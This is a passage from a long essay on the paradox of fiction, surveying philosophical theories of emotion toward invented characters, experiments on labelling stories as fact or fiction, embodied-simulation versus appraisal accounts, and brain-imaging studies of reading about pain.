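Gregory Currie thinks that imagination takes the place of belief when we read fiction. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* adopts a "belief-like imagining" that a Dark Lord wants a ring, without believing it. The reader draws conclusions from this imagining and has feelings about it, much as they would with a belief, but the process runs "offline", without its usual connection to action.

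Currie calls this kind of imagining primary, because it concerns what is true in the story. In secondary imagining, the reader takes the position of Frodo, the hobbit who inherits the ring, finds that they are surprised and scared, and attributes those feelings to him. This is close to Oatley's account of taking on a character's goals and has a similar weakness. Carroll objects that readers seldom need to do it, because Frodo's words and actions already make his fear obvious.

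Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin (2006) argue that the mental systems that produce feeling respond to imagination much as they respond to belief, but the systems that guide action don't. A person who imagines a fire may sweat, but won't leave the building as they would if they believed it was burning. The psychologist Paul Harris offers some support from his work on young children, who can be overcome with fear of a monster under the bed even when they know it isn't real. Older children and adults get better at controlling such feelings, though they don't lose them.

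Both theories are open to the objection that they posit more kinds of mental state than they need. If ordinary emotions explain what readers feel, it is simpler to say that readers have ordinary emotions about unusual objects. Currie can reply that we identify a mental state by what it does, and that a state that never leads anyone to help isn't ordinary pity. But this relies on a disputed theory of mental states. Weinberg and Meskin's account may explain how tears for Mercutio come about, but it doesn't answer Radford's complaint that those tears make no sense.

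### A quarrel mostly about a name

Suppose a reader cries when the doctor tells Zack he has six months to live, though the reader knows Zack is invented. Radford would expect the tears, but he would expect the sorrow to be milder and briefer than for a real boy, and mixed with admiration for the storytelling. He notes that people who weep at the theatre also go on eating chocolates. Walton would expect the same tears and much the same sensations. Lamarque and Carroll would expect real sorrow, presumably stronger the more vividly the reader thinks of Zack. Currie, Weinberg and Meskin would expect a feeling like any other, except that it won't lead the reader to try to visit Zack in hospital.

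Measuring a reader's skin conductance is unlikely to settle whether sorrow for a fictional character is a real emotion, because philosophers mostly agree about what happens in the reader and disagree about whether to call it pity. They also disagree about whether the response is reasonable, which depends partly on what "reasonable" means. An emotion can fit its object, as fear fits a dangerous dog. Sorrow fits Zack's situation because, within the story, it is very sad. One can still hold, as Friend does, that an emotion is *correct* only if its object exists, which would make sorrow for Zack incorrect but not irrational.

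Tullmann and Buckwalter, in *Does the paradox of fiction exist?* (2014), argue that there may be no paradox to solve. When Radford and Walton were writing, many philosophers held that an emotion consists at least partly of a belief, so that sorrow would require a belief that something bad had happened. It follows easily from such a theory that we can feel only for what we believe to exist, but few philosophers now hold the theory in that form. Tullmann and Buckwalter examine several leading theories of emotion and find that none requires the objects of emotion to "exist" in the sense that the paradox depends on. Because the word means different things in different premises, the claims may not contradict each other.

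Cova and Teroni, in *Le paradoxe de la fiction*, reply that the paradox came from the incoherence Radford saw between our reactions to fictional and non-fictional events, not from theories of emotion. They are right about Radford, who argues from the examples of the liar and the playgoer and hardly mentions a theory. But their defence still leaves an unexplained difference between two kinds of case. This is a smaller problem than the one in the textbooks, and Weston had already suggested an explanation. A reader's sorrow for Zack is therefore a real emotion on most current accounts of what emotions are. Experiments are needed to find out how strong it is compared with sorrow for a boy the reader believes is real.

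### One story, two labels

Researchers can test what belief adds to an emotion by giving people the same material and telling some that it is true and others that it is made up. Early attempts had flaws. In 2009 Thalia Goldstein found that people rated film clips as equally sad whether the clips were supposedly based on real or invented events. But the clips came from popular films such as *Kramer vs. Kramer*, so everyone was watching actors.

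Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016), in *The paradox of fiction*, avoided that problem by using realistic clips. They showed 29 young adults 36 silent videos, each four to five seconds long on average, and a third of them unpleasant. The word REAL or FICTION appeared before each block of nine clips. Viewers believed the "fiction" clips came from mock documentaries, and each clip carried the real label for some viewers and the fiction label for others. The researchers recorded skin conductance during this viewing. Afterwards people watched all the clips again without labels and rated them.

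Viewers rated the emotional intensity of unpleasant clips 5.48 on a scale from 0 to 7 if they had first seen them as real, and 5.02 if they had first seen them as fiction. Whether clips were labeled real or fiction made no significant difference to ratings of pleasant or neutral clips. Skin conductance rose more for emotional clips than for neutral ones, but the label did not affect it (for unpleasant clips, it was 0.44 with the real label and 0.42 with the fiction label).

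The fiction label may not have been very convincing. On a scale from 0 (real) to 7 (fictional), people rated the unpleasant clips 1.46 when they were labelled real and 2.15 when they were labelled fiction. So they took even the "fiction" clips to be mostly real, and a label they fully believed might have had a larger effect. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* also raises the concern that clips of a few seconds may be too short for full immersion.

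A later experiment, reported in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, did find bodily differences. With the fiction label, people's hearts slowed more, their skin conductance changed, and a brain response called the late positive potential, which is usually larger for emotional material, was smaller. These results are hard to interpret together because a smaller brain response suggests less emotion, while a slowing heart often accompanies closer attention. The label could have reduced one part of the reaction and increased another.

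*The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* describes a comparison of real social rejections with improvised, fictional ones. People's heart, muscle and brain responses to the two were positively correlated, but their skin conductance responses were not. People who reacted strongly to a real rejection therefore tended to react strongly to a fictional one, but the correlations don't show that the two reactions were equally strong.

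There is less evidence that labelling a written story as fact or fiction changes what readers feel. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment in which 2,100 people each read one of four short Dutch stories, between about 340 and 880 words long. Half were told that the author was a columnist who always starts from a real event, and the rest that he writes short fiction from his imagination. The label made no difference to reading time, absorption in the story or emotional engagement with the main character, and by itself it had no significant effect on any of roughly 18 measures. Its effect on how sad readers rated the story depended on whether the narration was in the first or third person, and its effect on how literary they rated it depended on how much they liked fiction. With so many measures, a couple of results like these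 could easily be chance.

Even so, the study can't rule out a modest effect. The estimated difference in transportation between the labels was 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.23. Those figures are consistent with a true difference of nearly half a point, about the size of the effect Sperduti and colleagues found. The contrast between the labels was also mild, because fiction writers often start from real events too.

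In earlier studies, readers who thought a text came from a newspaper read it faster and remembered the events better, while those who thought it came from a novel remembered the wording better. Hartung and colleagues suspect that genre is responsible, because people read a newspaper to find out what happened and a novel to enjoy it, and would do so even if the novel were true.

In *Fact vs fiction* (2014), Ulrike Altmann and colleagues compared brain activity when people read stories labelled factual or fictional. They scanned 24 people reading 80 stories with an average of 48 words, half negative and half neutral. A randomly assigned label appeared for three seconds before each story. People answered questions faster about stories labelled factual. Areas involved in movement were also more active during these stories, which the researchers interpreted as readers reconstructing what had been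 done. When stories were labelled fictional, regions towards the front of the brain and along its midline were more active. Jacobs and Willems, in *The Fictive Brain* (2018), interpret this as readers imagining what might have happened. Arthur Jacobs was also an author of the 2014 study.

Both interpretations infer a mental process from brain activity (a reverse inference), and neither concerns how much anyone felt. The dorsal anterior cingulate, one of the regions that responded more to fiction, overlaps with part of the shared pain network. This overlap doesn't show that invented pain hurts readers more, because the region is also active in many tasks that require mental effort.

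### Whose life the story resembles

Viewers' own experiences also mattered in both experiments. Goldstein found that people who had lived through something like the main character's experience rated the clips as sadder and more anxious, whatever the label. Sperduti and colleagues asked viewers how strongly each clip brought back a personal memory, and clips that evoked more memories got higher ratings for intensity.

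They also write that personal memories "counteracted" the effect of the fiction label, which would mean that a story close to one's own life is moving whether or not it is true. Their statistics don't support this, because the interaction between memory and label was not significant for any kind of clip. For unpleasant clips, even the simple link between memory and intensity was not significant, though it was clear for pleasant ones. Goldstein's result is better evidence about sorrow, but people whose parents divorced may differ from other viewers in more than their memories.

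On this evidence, being told that a story is invented changes the reader's purpose more than their feelings. It may weaken the response to unpleasant scenes, by perhaps half a point out of seven, and its effect on the body is unclear. But these experiments ended soon after the clip or story, and Radford thought that the largest differences came later. People go on grieving for a young man who has really died, but Mercutio will "be born again to die again at the next performance". A reader who believes Zack is a real patient might feel little more during those few sentences than one who knows he is invented, and still be thinking about him a month later.

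## How could printed words reach the systems that produce feeling?

Readers see the same printed words whether they take Zack for a real patient or know he is invented. If they feel anything, those words have affected the systems in the brain and body that produce feeling, but researchers disagree about how. Supporters of **embodied simulation** think we understand another person's injury partly by re-using the states our own brains and bodies are in when we are hurt, so the feeling is part of the understanding. Supporters of **appraisal** think the reader first works out what has happened and then judges it, and that this judgement produces the feeling. Supporters of **association** think the brain stores word meanings apart from its sensory and bodily systems, and that understanding a word then activates those systems because experience has linked the two.

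A scene near the end of Virginia Woolf's novel *Mrs. Dalloway* (1925) illustrates the differences. Clarissa Dalloway is giving a party when she overhears talk of a young war veteran who killed himself that day by jumping from a window. Woolf writes that "through him, blundering, bruising, went the rusty spikes". As in the story about Bill and the fence, Woolf doesn't name the pain.

### Understanding with the body

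Embodied simulation grew out of recordings from monkeys. In the 1990s Vittorio Gallese and other researchers in Parma found cells in the macaque's premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, that fired both when the monkey grasped a peanut and when it watched somebody else grasp one. These cells are called mirror neurons. Researchers later found that areas of the human brain involved in moving the mouth, hand or foot respond when people watch somebody bite, grasp or kick. Gallese concluded that we understand what others are doing, without reasoning about it, by using the same brain mechanisms we use to act ourselves. He extended the idea to emotions and sensations.

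Wojciehowski and Gallese apply the theory to literature in *How Stories Make Us Feel* (2011). They describe embodied simulation as "mandatory" and "pre-rational", and give two reasons to think words can set it off. The first is that parts of the premotor cortex respond to words and sentences about actions. The second, which Mar and Oatley also cite, is that imagining something overlaps with doing it, in the body as well as the brain. When people imagine exercising, their heartbeat and breathing speed up, and more so the harder the imagined effort. On this theory, a reader who understands Woolf's sentence enters a faint version of the state they would be in if a spike went through them. Wojciehowski and Gallese call the result the Feeling of Body.

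Unlike Oatley's account, this would explain the pain in Bill's leg, because readers can re-use their own pain system without adopting anyone's goals.

Wojciehowski and Gallese also suggest that fiction often moves people more than real life does, because a reader sits still, in safety, with nothing to respond to, and can devote more capacity to simulating. They offer no measurement of this. They report that the brain's movement areas respond more strongly to a person acting in front of us than to a film of the same action, which is evidence against their suggestion.

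In Woolf's novel, Clarissa reacts physically to the news that a young man has killed himself: "Always her body went through it first". Wojciehowski and Gallese call this a convincing picture of embodied simulation. But the passage is evidence of what Woolf believed, not of whether the theory is true, and even in the novel Clarissa's body reacts only after she has understood the news.

Their other example is a sonnet by Dante in which the god of Love feeds the poet's burning heart to Beatrice. They suggest that a reader's shock might be erotic, appalling, delicious or disgusting, and they accept that neuroscience cannot determine which. If the theory is compatible with all of those reactions, finding any one of them doesn't support it.

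The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a more general theory in 1999, in which all concepts are simulations. Seeing sharp things, touching them and being hurt by them activates the brain's systems for vision, touch and feeling. The brain stores parts of these patterns of activity and can partly re-enact them later. Having the concept of a spike means being able to produce such re-enactments, perhaps of a thin upright shape, cold metal and a flinch. Abstract concepts work the same way, but they combine re-enactments of physical events and of what was going on in one's own mind. Re-enactments can be incomplete and unconscious, so a reader might use one without noticing any image or feeling.

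If that is right, the flinch is part of what "spike" means to the reader. Ostarek and Huettig write in *Six challenges for embodiment research* (2019) that this kind of view went from fringe to mainstream in twenty years. Barsalou's later account, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (2020), is milder. He describes cognition as emerging when classic cognitive processes interact with the senses, the body and the environment, which gives non-bodily processes a larger role.

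### Understanding first, feeling afterwards

On the appraisal account, the reader first builds a situation model. Jacobs and Willems describe how readers do this by combining what the text states with what they know about the world, and by inferring how one event connects to the next. Woolf's passage requires a lot of inference. Just before the spikes are mentioned, the ground "flashed" up, and the reader has to realise that this is how the ground looks to somebody falling. The spikes cannot have moved, so the reader must also infer that the man landed on them and that they probably belong to a railing below the window.

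Once the reader has worked this out, their model of the scene includes an impaled man, and they can judge what has happened to him. It is terrible and irreversible, and he was young. The reader feels horror and pity because of this judgement. Oatley's reader makes a similar judgement when Elizabeth Bennet's hopes suffer a setback, but readers can also judge events by their own values, so the same wound can produce different feelings. If the man on the railings had been chasing a child with a knife, many readers would be relieved.

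This account does not easily explain why people often wince at a description of an injury before they have considered whether it is sad or deserved. A defender can say that some judgements are fast and unconscious, including the judgement that sharp metal has entered a body. That is plausible, but a judgement so quick and simple is hard to distinguish from a learned reflex.

### Meanings with connections to the body

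Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza set out the association account in 2008. On their view, a reader who knows what a spike is has abstract knowledge that it is a pointed object, usually metal, that can pierce things. This knowledge is connected to the systems for seeing, moving and feeling, so activity spreads to those systems when the reader sees the word. That activity can be a result of understanding the word without being part of understanding it, just as a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings salivates at the sound but doesn't use its salivary glands to hear it.

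Mahon and Caramazza think that these connections enrich a concept with sensory and bodily information, and that a person who lost this information would still have the concept in a thinner form. Peter Lang's theory of emotional imagery is related to this account but more detailed, and it includes the body's responses in the learned network.

Association explains why a single nasty word can make somebody grimace. It explains reactions to whole sentences less well, because the same words can move readers in one context and not in another. Hardly anyone is moved by "rusty spikes" in a scrap dealer's inventory. Feelings would have to be associated with the meaning of the sentence as well as its words, and the reader would still need something like a situation model to understand that meaning.

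### Predictions that separate the accounts

| | When do bodily systems become active? | What if damage or another task disrupts them? | What about a reader who never had the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embodied simulation** | While the reader is understanding the words | Understanding becomes slower or poorer | The reader grasps only part of the meaning |
| **Appraisal** | After the reader has understood and judged the event | Understanding survives, but feeling may weaken | The reader understands the event and can still find it terrible |
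| **Association** | After the meaning, perhaps by a fraction of a second | Understanding survives but may lose some richness | The reader understands the words but lacks the learned bodily response |

Appraisal and association make similar predictions about damage, but different ones about a sentence in which the spikes just miss the man. Readers should feel relief if they are judging the event, but should still wince if their bodies are responding to the words, which are nearly the same as when the spikes hit him. Association may also explain why raters judged that a woman was in some pain on a morning when her back did not hurt, although they were rating her pain and not their own feelings.

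The question about missing capacities matters most for a text-only system, which has never had any of them. If Barsalou's 1999 theory is right, such a system has at best a fragment of the concept of a spike. If Mahon and Caramazza are right, lacking a body doesn't by itself rule out having the concept.

Most of the evidence cited in this debate is weaker than it looks, because activity in a bodily system during reading fits all three accounts. Suppose that while a person reads about the spikes, a scanner shows activity in a region that also responds to their own injuries. It could be part of how they understand the sentence, a result of their horror, or activity that spread from the meaning of "spikes". Caramazza and colleagues (2014) note more generally that researchers disagree about whether the many findings in this field support embodiment or are equally consistent with classical theories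 of the mind.

Functional MRI is too slow to settle the matter by showing which comes first. Faster methods have detected visual activity as early as 200 milliseconds after a word begins, which is early enough to be part of understanding, but a well-practised association could be just as quick. Late activity would not refute simulation either, since Barsalou and colleagues themselves hold that associations between words act first and that simulation follows when a task needs it.

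Interference is a better test. If a bodily system contributes to understanding, disrupting it should make only sentences that concern that system harder to understand.

### Reading without a frown

David Havas and colleagues tried this with botulinum toxin, which temporarily paralyses muscles. They recruited people who were about to have their first cosmetic injections in the frowning muscle, and timed them reading angry, sad and happy sentences just before the injection and again two weeks later. The sentences described situations and rarely mentioned an emotion, as in "The pushy telemarketer won't let you return to dinner," one of the angry ones. In *Cosmetic Use of Botulinum Toxin-A Affects Processing of Emotional Language* (2010), they reported that the injections slowed reading of the angry and sad sentences, which described situations that would normally make people frown, but not the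 happy ones.

The design is clever because people who were merely tired or distracted at the second session should have read every kind of sentence more slowly. Havas told UW–Madison's news service that the difference in reading time was small.

Mood is the most obvious rival explanation, but an unlikely one for the patients in the reading experiment. A cheerful person might take longer over sad sentences because they clash with how that person feels, and *The interactions between botulinum-toxin-based facial treatments and embodied emotions* reports that cosmetic patients were in a better mood after treatment for frown lines. But Havas and Matheson (2013), in *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension*, write that the patients in the reading experiment had no change in negative feeling and a slight loss of positive feeling. A comparison with people given a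 dummy injection would have been more convincing.

Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that frowning is necessary for understanding, because the patients could still read the sentences, only more slowly. Mahon and Caramazza could reply that the patients had lost some of the richness that bodily information adds, and an appraisal theorist could say that they understood the sentences but took longer to be sure how bad the events were. The result also doesn't directly test Gallese's theory, because the simulation he describes happens in the brain and the toxin paralyses a muscle.

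Havas and Matheson's own explanation combines parts of several accounts. They propose that a sudden turn for the worse in a story changes the reader's expression, as it would in life, and that signals from the face then prepare the reader for what is likely to come next. A reader who frowned when the young man threw himself from the window would be readier for the spikes. If so, feeling arises while the reader is still making sense of the story and helps them understand the rest.

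In an earlier experiment, people read while holding a pen either in their teeth, which forces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. They read pleasant sentences faster with the smile and unpleasant ones faster without it. The pen made no difference when people only had to recognise single words from those sentences, which counts against the idea that feeling spreads from individual words. The pen technique became famous because it seemed to make cartoons funnier, but 17 laboratories that repeated that experiment together did not find the effect, so the reading result needs repeating too.

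Baumeister, Papa and Foroni (2016) found in *Deeper than skin deep* that after botulinum toxin injections, people rated slightly emotional sentences as less emotional than before, but their ratings of very emotional sentences did not show the same drop. Facial feedback may help most when a reader is unsure how to feel, so it may matter less for a scene as clear as a man on railings.

### Handing over a pen

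The best-known behavioural evidence for embodied language came from Arthur Glenberg, who was Havas's adviser, and Michael Kaschak. In 2002 they asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards their body or away from it. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away, such as "You handed the pen to Art". People responded faster when their own movement matched the direction in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time of about 1,766. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect. It would be expected if understanding a sentence means rehearsing the movement it describes, because a matching movement would already be partly prepared.

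Other researchers reported similar effects, but in 2015 Megan Papesh published nine experiments, eight of which failed to produce one. Glenberg and Kaschak then joined a much larger test, which Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) report in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed the data from 1,278 of them. Participants held down a key while listening to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer to them or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The researchers decided in advance to treat an effect below 2.5% as negligible.

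No laboratory found a reliable effect of matching the direction of movement to the sentence. Native English speakers who heard a sentence about movement towards them took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to lift their finger when they had to move towards themselves, and 1,929 when they had to move away. For sentences about movement away, the times were 1,941 and 1,942. Among native speakers, the plausible range for the effect was about −0.6% to 0.4%.

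Morey and colleagues accept that this undermines one source of evidence for embodied language. They argue that it doesn't refute the whole approach, because other experiments used different methods and brain imaging shows motor activity while people process language. That defence is fair, but the imaging evidence fits all three accounts. Even a successful replication wouldn't have singled out embodied simulation, since a learned connection between "handed you" and an arm movement could also speed up a matching response.

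The other behavioural evidence is also problematic because the effects don't all go in the same direction. Havas and Matheson describe an experiment by Scorolli and colleagues in which people who heard a sentence about lifting something light, such as a pillow, were then slower to lift a light box and faster to lift a heavy one. Supporters of the simulation theory explain faster responses by saying that the simulation has prepared the movement, and slower ones by saying that it is occupying the system the movement needs. Both explanations can be true, but until someone can predict which effect will occur, either result will seem to confirm the theory.

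### Do mirror neurons explain understanding?

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok has criticised the foundation of Gallese's theory. In a 2009 paper on eight problems with the mirror-neuron theory, he argued that nobody had shown that monkeys need their mirror neurons to understand what they see. He also pointed to people with brain damage who can no longer perform certain actions but still recognise them. If we understood an action by re-using the system that performs it, losing the ability to perform it should also impair our understanding of it.

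Wojciehowski and Gallese can reply that a patient who has lost the bodily route to understanding could still use a detached one. They offer the Feeling of Body as a complement to working out what others think, and they describe embodied simulation as running in parallel with a detached, third-person description of the social world. This reply protects the theory but makes it much more modest, because re-using the body is then one way of understanding an action rather than a requirement. It also fits awkwardly with their claim that simulation is mandatory. The 2023 consensus paper *Ecological Meanings* likewise concludes that embodied theories need refining because simulation is flexible.

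Wojciehowski and Gallese warn that brain imaging loses much of its value unless researchers also study single neurons in animals. This is a further problem for research on stories, because researchers can study the neurons monkeys use to grasp peanuts, but monkeys can't read.

### Readers who cannot picture the scene

*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) reports a preregistered test of 30 people with aphantasia, who have little or no voluntary visual imagery, and 29 people without it. They saw pairs of words and decided whether the second named a physical part of the first, as horns are part of a bull. For some participants, the pairs that called for a "no" were unrelated, like "apple" and "cloud", so they could do well by noticing whether the words went together. For the others, those pairs were related too, like "banana" and "chimpanzee",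 and the researchers assumed that these participants had to simulate the object to answer.

People took longer on the harder version, averaging 956 milliseconds for correct pairs against 819 in the easier one. In the harder version, how quickly they answered also depended on visual facts about the object, mainly whether the part tends to appear in people's first mental picture of it. Both results held for people with and without aphantasia. Speed and colleagues conclude that simulation during language comprehension is separate from voluntary imagery and occurs without it, as one would expect from Barsalou's idea of unconscious re-enactment.

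The evidence is fairly weak. Each person did only one version of the task, so each version had roughly 15 people from each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. The visual ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in response times. Speed and colleagues also acknowledge that people might have answered from abstract knowledge. A person can know that a bull's horns are prominent without re-enacting the sight of a bull, and Mahon and Caramazza would expect readers with aphantasia to know it too.

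Together, these experiments make it unlikely that readers *must* re-use their own bodily systems to understand a sentence. They are compatible with the body making a small contribution, especially when the emotional meaning is slight or uncertain. But Havas's patients read about telemarketers, Morey's participants heard about pens, and Speed's judged the horns of bulls, so none of them had to understand a wound. Embodied simulation may be most likely to contribute to understanding pain, because people know pain mainly from having felt it, while anyone can describe handing over a pen from the outside.

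## What does the brain do when people read about another's pain?

Brain-imaging researchers have had people read about pain and injury, first in single words and later in short stories. They focused mainly on the shared pain network, chiefly the anterior insula and the middle cingulate. If reading can engage these regions too, the response doesn't depend on seeing a face or hearing a cry.

An fMRI result is always a difference between two conditions, so its meaning depends on what the researchers compared the painful text with. It also depends on what they asked people to do while reading, because only some researchers asked readers what they felt.

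### Single words

Someone who reads a single word like "headache" has nobody to empathize with, so any response in the brain's pain regions has to come from the word's meaning and the reader's own history of headaches. Experiments with single words are therefore better tests of learned associations than of empathy.

In 2007 Gu and Han had people read descriptions of events, each one or two Chinese characters long, and judge how painful the events would be. According to *Distinct roles of the ‘Shared Pain’ and ‘Theory of Mind’ networks* (Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe, 2012), painful events produced more activity than neutral ones in the insula and in the secondary sensory cortex, a region that processes touch. Activity in the middle cingulate did not differ between the two. Gu and Han concluded that rating pain described in words is essentially different from being in pain.

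In *Words hurt* (2023), Borelli, Benuzzi and colleagues tested the same 34 women, aged 18 to 34, with both words and real pain. In one session, the women read 102 Italian nouns, each shown on a screen for just over a second. Seventeen concerned physical pain, such as the word for headache, 17 concerned social pain, such as "abandonment", and 17 were unpleasant but unrelated to pain, such as "rubbish". The rest were pleasant, so that the list would not be entirely negative. In the other session, at least two days before or after, an experimenter touched the back of each woman's left hand 42 times, half with a rubber tip and half with a fine steel wire under a weight set to cause her moderate pain.

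The wire produced more activity than the rubber in both insulae, the middle cingulate, the areas for touch and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Words for physical pain, compared with the other unpleasant words, raised activity in only one cluster, on the left side. It covered the supramarginal gyrus, a fold of cortex above and behind the ear, and part of the postcentral gyrus, the strip that receives touch from the body. This cluster overlapped with the response to the wire in 20 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain.

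Words for social pain raised activity in a far larger area, including the anterior insula, much of the cingulate cortex and the thalamus. This activity overlapped with the response to the wire in more than 1,800 voxels. The result is surprising at first, because a prick in the hand seems to have more in common with "headache" than with "abandonment". Borelli and colleagues suggest that words for physical pain engage the sensory side of pain, while words for social pain engage its unpleasantness.

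A simpler explanation is that the social words were stronger. The women rated them as conveying more intense and more unpleasant pain than the physical ones. This seems to be true of the vocabulary in general. In *The psycholinguistic and affective structure of words conveying pain* (Borelli, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2018), 1,020 Italians rated 512 pain words, and they rated the social ones as more negative, more arousing and more closely related to pain. But strength can't be the whole explanation either, because within each category, the 2023 experiment found no region that was more active for the words that a woman rated as more intense or unpleasant. The physical words were also more concrete than the others, which may account for some of the activity in the supramarginal gyrus.

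The two experiments with words seem to conflict on whether reading a word for physical pain engages the insula, probably because Gu and Han compared painful events with neutral ones, while Borelli and colleagues compared pain words with other unpleasant words. The insula may respond to anything unpleasant, in which case "headache" would activate it more than a neutral word would, but not more than "rubbish". In the 2023 experiment, both anterior insulae also responded significantly more to the wire than to either kind of pain word.

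The women rated how unpleasant the pain conveyed by each word was. They weren't asked whether reading the word was unpleasant, so the title *Words hurt* goes further than the data.

### A broken ankle and a rejected proposal

The 41 people who read stories like Bill's in the scanner each read 72 from a set of 144, half of which were painless versions of the other half. Some stories are about physical pain. Joe slides in to win the ball in a soccer game, and either breaks his ankle or gets up and dribbles away. Others are about emotional pain. John proposes to his girlfriend on a hike, and she says no or yes. In a third group, the character is mistaken about something. Ellen has passed the exam she needs to graduate, but her professor has switched her result with that of a student who failed, and she cries when she looks it up online. In the painless version, she gets the result of a student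 who did even better, and she smiles.

Bruneau and colleagues chose which brain regions to study by scanning a separate group of people while they watched somebody receive painful electric shocks to the hand and while they received shocks themselves. They then measured how the regions that had responded to the shocks responded to the stories. They used the later part of each response because the painful and painless versions of a story began the same way.

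The left insula responded more to injuries like Joe's broken ankle than to their painless versions, but not significantly more to rejections like John's or tears like Ellen's than to their happy versions. A region of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, responded more to the rejections and tears than to their happy versions, but not significantly more to the injuries than to their painless versions. The middle cingulate and the thalamus responded more to the painful version in all three groups. The secondary sensory cortex responded more to stories about bodily events than to stories about emotions, whether or not anybody was hurt, so it responded to Joe's dribbling too.

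This weakens the suspicion that the insula responds to anything unpleasant, at least for stories. Readers in the scanner rated the emotional stories as involving slightly more pain or suffering than the physical ones (3.5 against 3.3 on a four-point scale). If the left insula tracked unpleasantness in general, it should have responded to John's rejection as well. But the evidence that it is selective comes only from regions chosen in advance. When the researchers searched the whole brain for places where physical harm had a larger effect than emotional harm, no region passed their threshold.

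Ellen's story is informative because the reader knows she has passed. The medial prefrontal region still responded more to tears like hers than to smiles, although the smiling characters were mistaken too. Its activity therefore seems to follow how the character feels about her situation, even when the reader knows the situation is fine. That fits mentalizing well, but the activity could also reflect the reader's pity for somebody crying over a clerical error, and the scan can't distinguish between the two.

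An earlier experiment by Immordino-Yang and colleagues (2009) doesn't fit this division. Participants watched documentary-style films about real people's injuries, losses and achievements, and the researchers later scanned them while reminding them of each story. The researchers reported no significant difference between physical and emotional pain in the medial prefrontal region or the left insula. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed films may produce stronger emotions, or that recalling a story may involve different brain activity from first taking it in. Either explanation would limit how far the short-story results apply to someone halfway through a novel.

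The responses to the stories were also small. In the insula, the middle cingulate and the secondary sensory cortex, activity fell below its resting level for every kind of story except those about physical pain. So when researchers report that a painful story "activates" these regions, they mean activity was higher than during a painless story, not necessarily that it was high.

### Ninety-six stories as ninety-six measurements

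Comparing Joe's two afternoons puts all physical pain in one category, so Bill's impaled leg counts the same as a burnt hand. Yet raters gave Bill 8.2 for physical pain and Liane, who grabs a hot light bulb, 6.9. The categories also hide mixtures of physical pain and emotional suffering. Bill got 6.3 for emotional suffering, the same as Mark, whom Christy turns down before he can give her flowers, but Mark got 2.9 for physical pain. Comparing Bill with Mark therefore gives two stories that are alike in emotional suffering but very different in physical pain.

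In 2013 Bruneau and colleagues used such differences between stories to reanalyse the same scans. Because the 2012 and 2013 papers report one experiment, neither replicates the other. The 2013 analysis left out the stories about mistaken beliefs because none involved physical pain, leaving 96 stories.

The method, called item analysis, averages over the readers to get one number for each story, then tests whether the pattern would probably hold for a new set of stories. An ordinary analysis instead gets one number for each reader by averaging over the stories in a category, and tests whether new readers would probably show the same difference between categories. Every reader saw 48 of the 96 stories, so about 20 people read each one. For each story, the researchers averaged these people's responses in a given part of the brain, such as the left insula. They then compared the 96 levels of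 activity with 96 ratings of pain to see whether the more painful stories went with more activity.

The stories' pain ratings correlated with activity in the left insula (0.44), the right insula (0.43) and the middle cingulate (0.47). The ratings therefore account for roughly a fifth of the variation in activity between stories, which is a lot for such short texts with different characters, settings and plots. They also helped to explain the response in the middle cingulate and the right insula even after allowing for whether the researchers had written a story to be about physical pain.

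Rated suffering correlated with activity in other regions, chiefly the medial prefrontal cortex (0.38 in the part located using the shocks). Rated pain correlated with slightly less activity there (−0.22). This separation is impressive because stories with more pain also tended to have more suffering. Bruneau and colleagues speculate that attending to pain and suffering in turn could be useful, because anyone who finds a child hanging from a fence should get him down before dealing with his fright. The weak negative correlation is little evidence for that idea.

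Vividness doesn't explain these results, even though stories with more suffering tended to be more vivid. No region's activity varied with vividness at the researchers' usual threshold, and accounting for vividness did not shrink the maps for pain and suffering.

Of the 17,027 voxels whose activity followed either pain or suffering, only 41 (0.2%) followed both. All 41 were in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back than the region usually linked to pain. The two responses are less separate than this figure suggests, because a voxel counted as shared only if it passed a strict threshold for both pain and suffering. A voxel that clearly followed pain and weakly followed suffering counted as following pain alone. The middle cingulate as a whole correlated weakly with suffering (0.21), and it also responded to emotional pain in the analysis by category.

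Activity in the secondary sensory cortex also correlated with rated pain in a whole-brain search, although its responses were low overall. This seems to conflict with Singer's view that sharing someone's pain involves its unpleasantness but not its sensory side. But the same cortex responded to Joe's dribbling, so readers may engage it by imagining any sort of movement or touch, and its activity is weak evidence that anyone felt something in the leg.

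### Readers who were not asked

The ratings in the item analysis came from people online, so the correlation of 0.44 is between one group's judgement of how much Bill was hurt and a different group's brain activity. It doesn't measure what the readers themselves felt. A reader whose insula responded strongly to Bill's story might have been horrified, or might only have understood how bad the injury was.

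Twenty of the readers in the scanner rated how much pain or suffering the character felt. The other 21 tried to imagine how the character felt about what had happened, and pressed a button when they finished reading. Most brain regions responded similarly in both groups, but in the imagining group the left insula was more active overall and the right insula responded more strongly to physical pain. Since the instruction to imagine encourages empathy, this is some evidence that insula activity is related to the reader's involvement. The difference was small, however, and nobody checked whether the imagining group felt more.

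Other evidence suggests that the response depends on attention. Bruneau and colleagues mention experiments in which a distracting task greatly reduced the insula's response to painful words and pictures, though not every experiment has found this. If the insula's response is part of the embodied simulation that Wojciehowski and Gallese call mandatory, it shouldn't fade when the reader is distracted.

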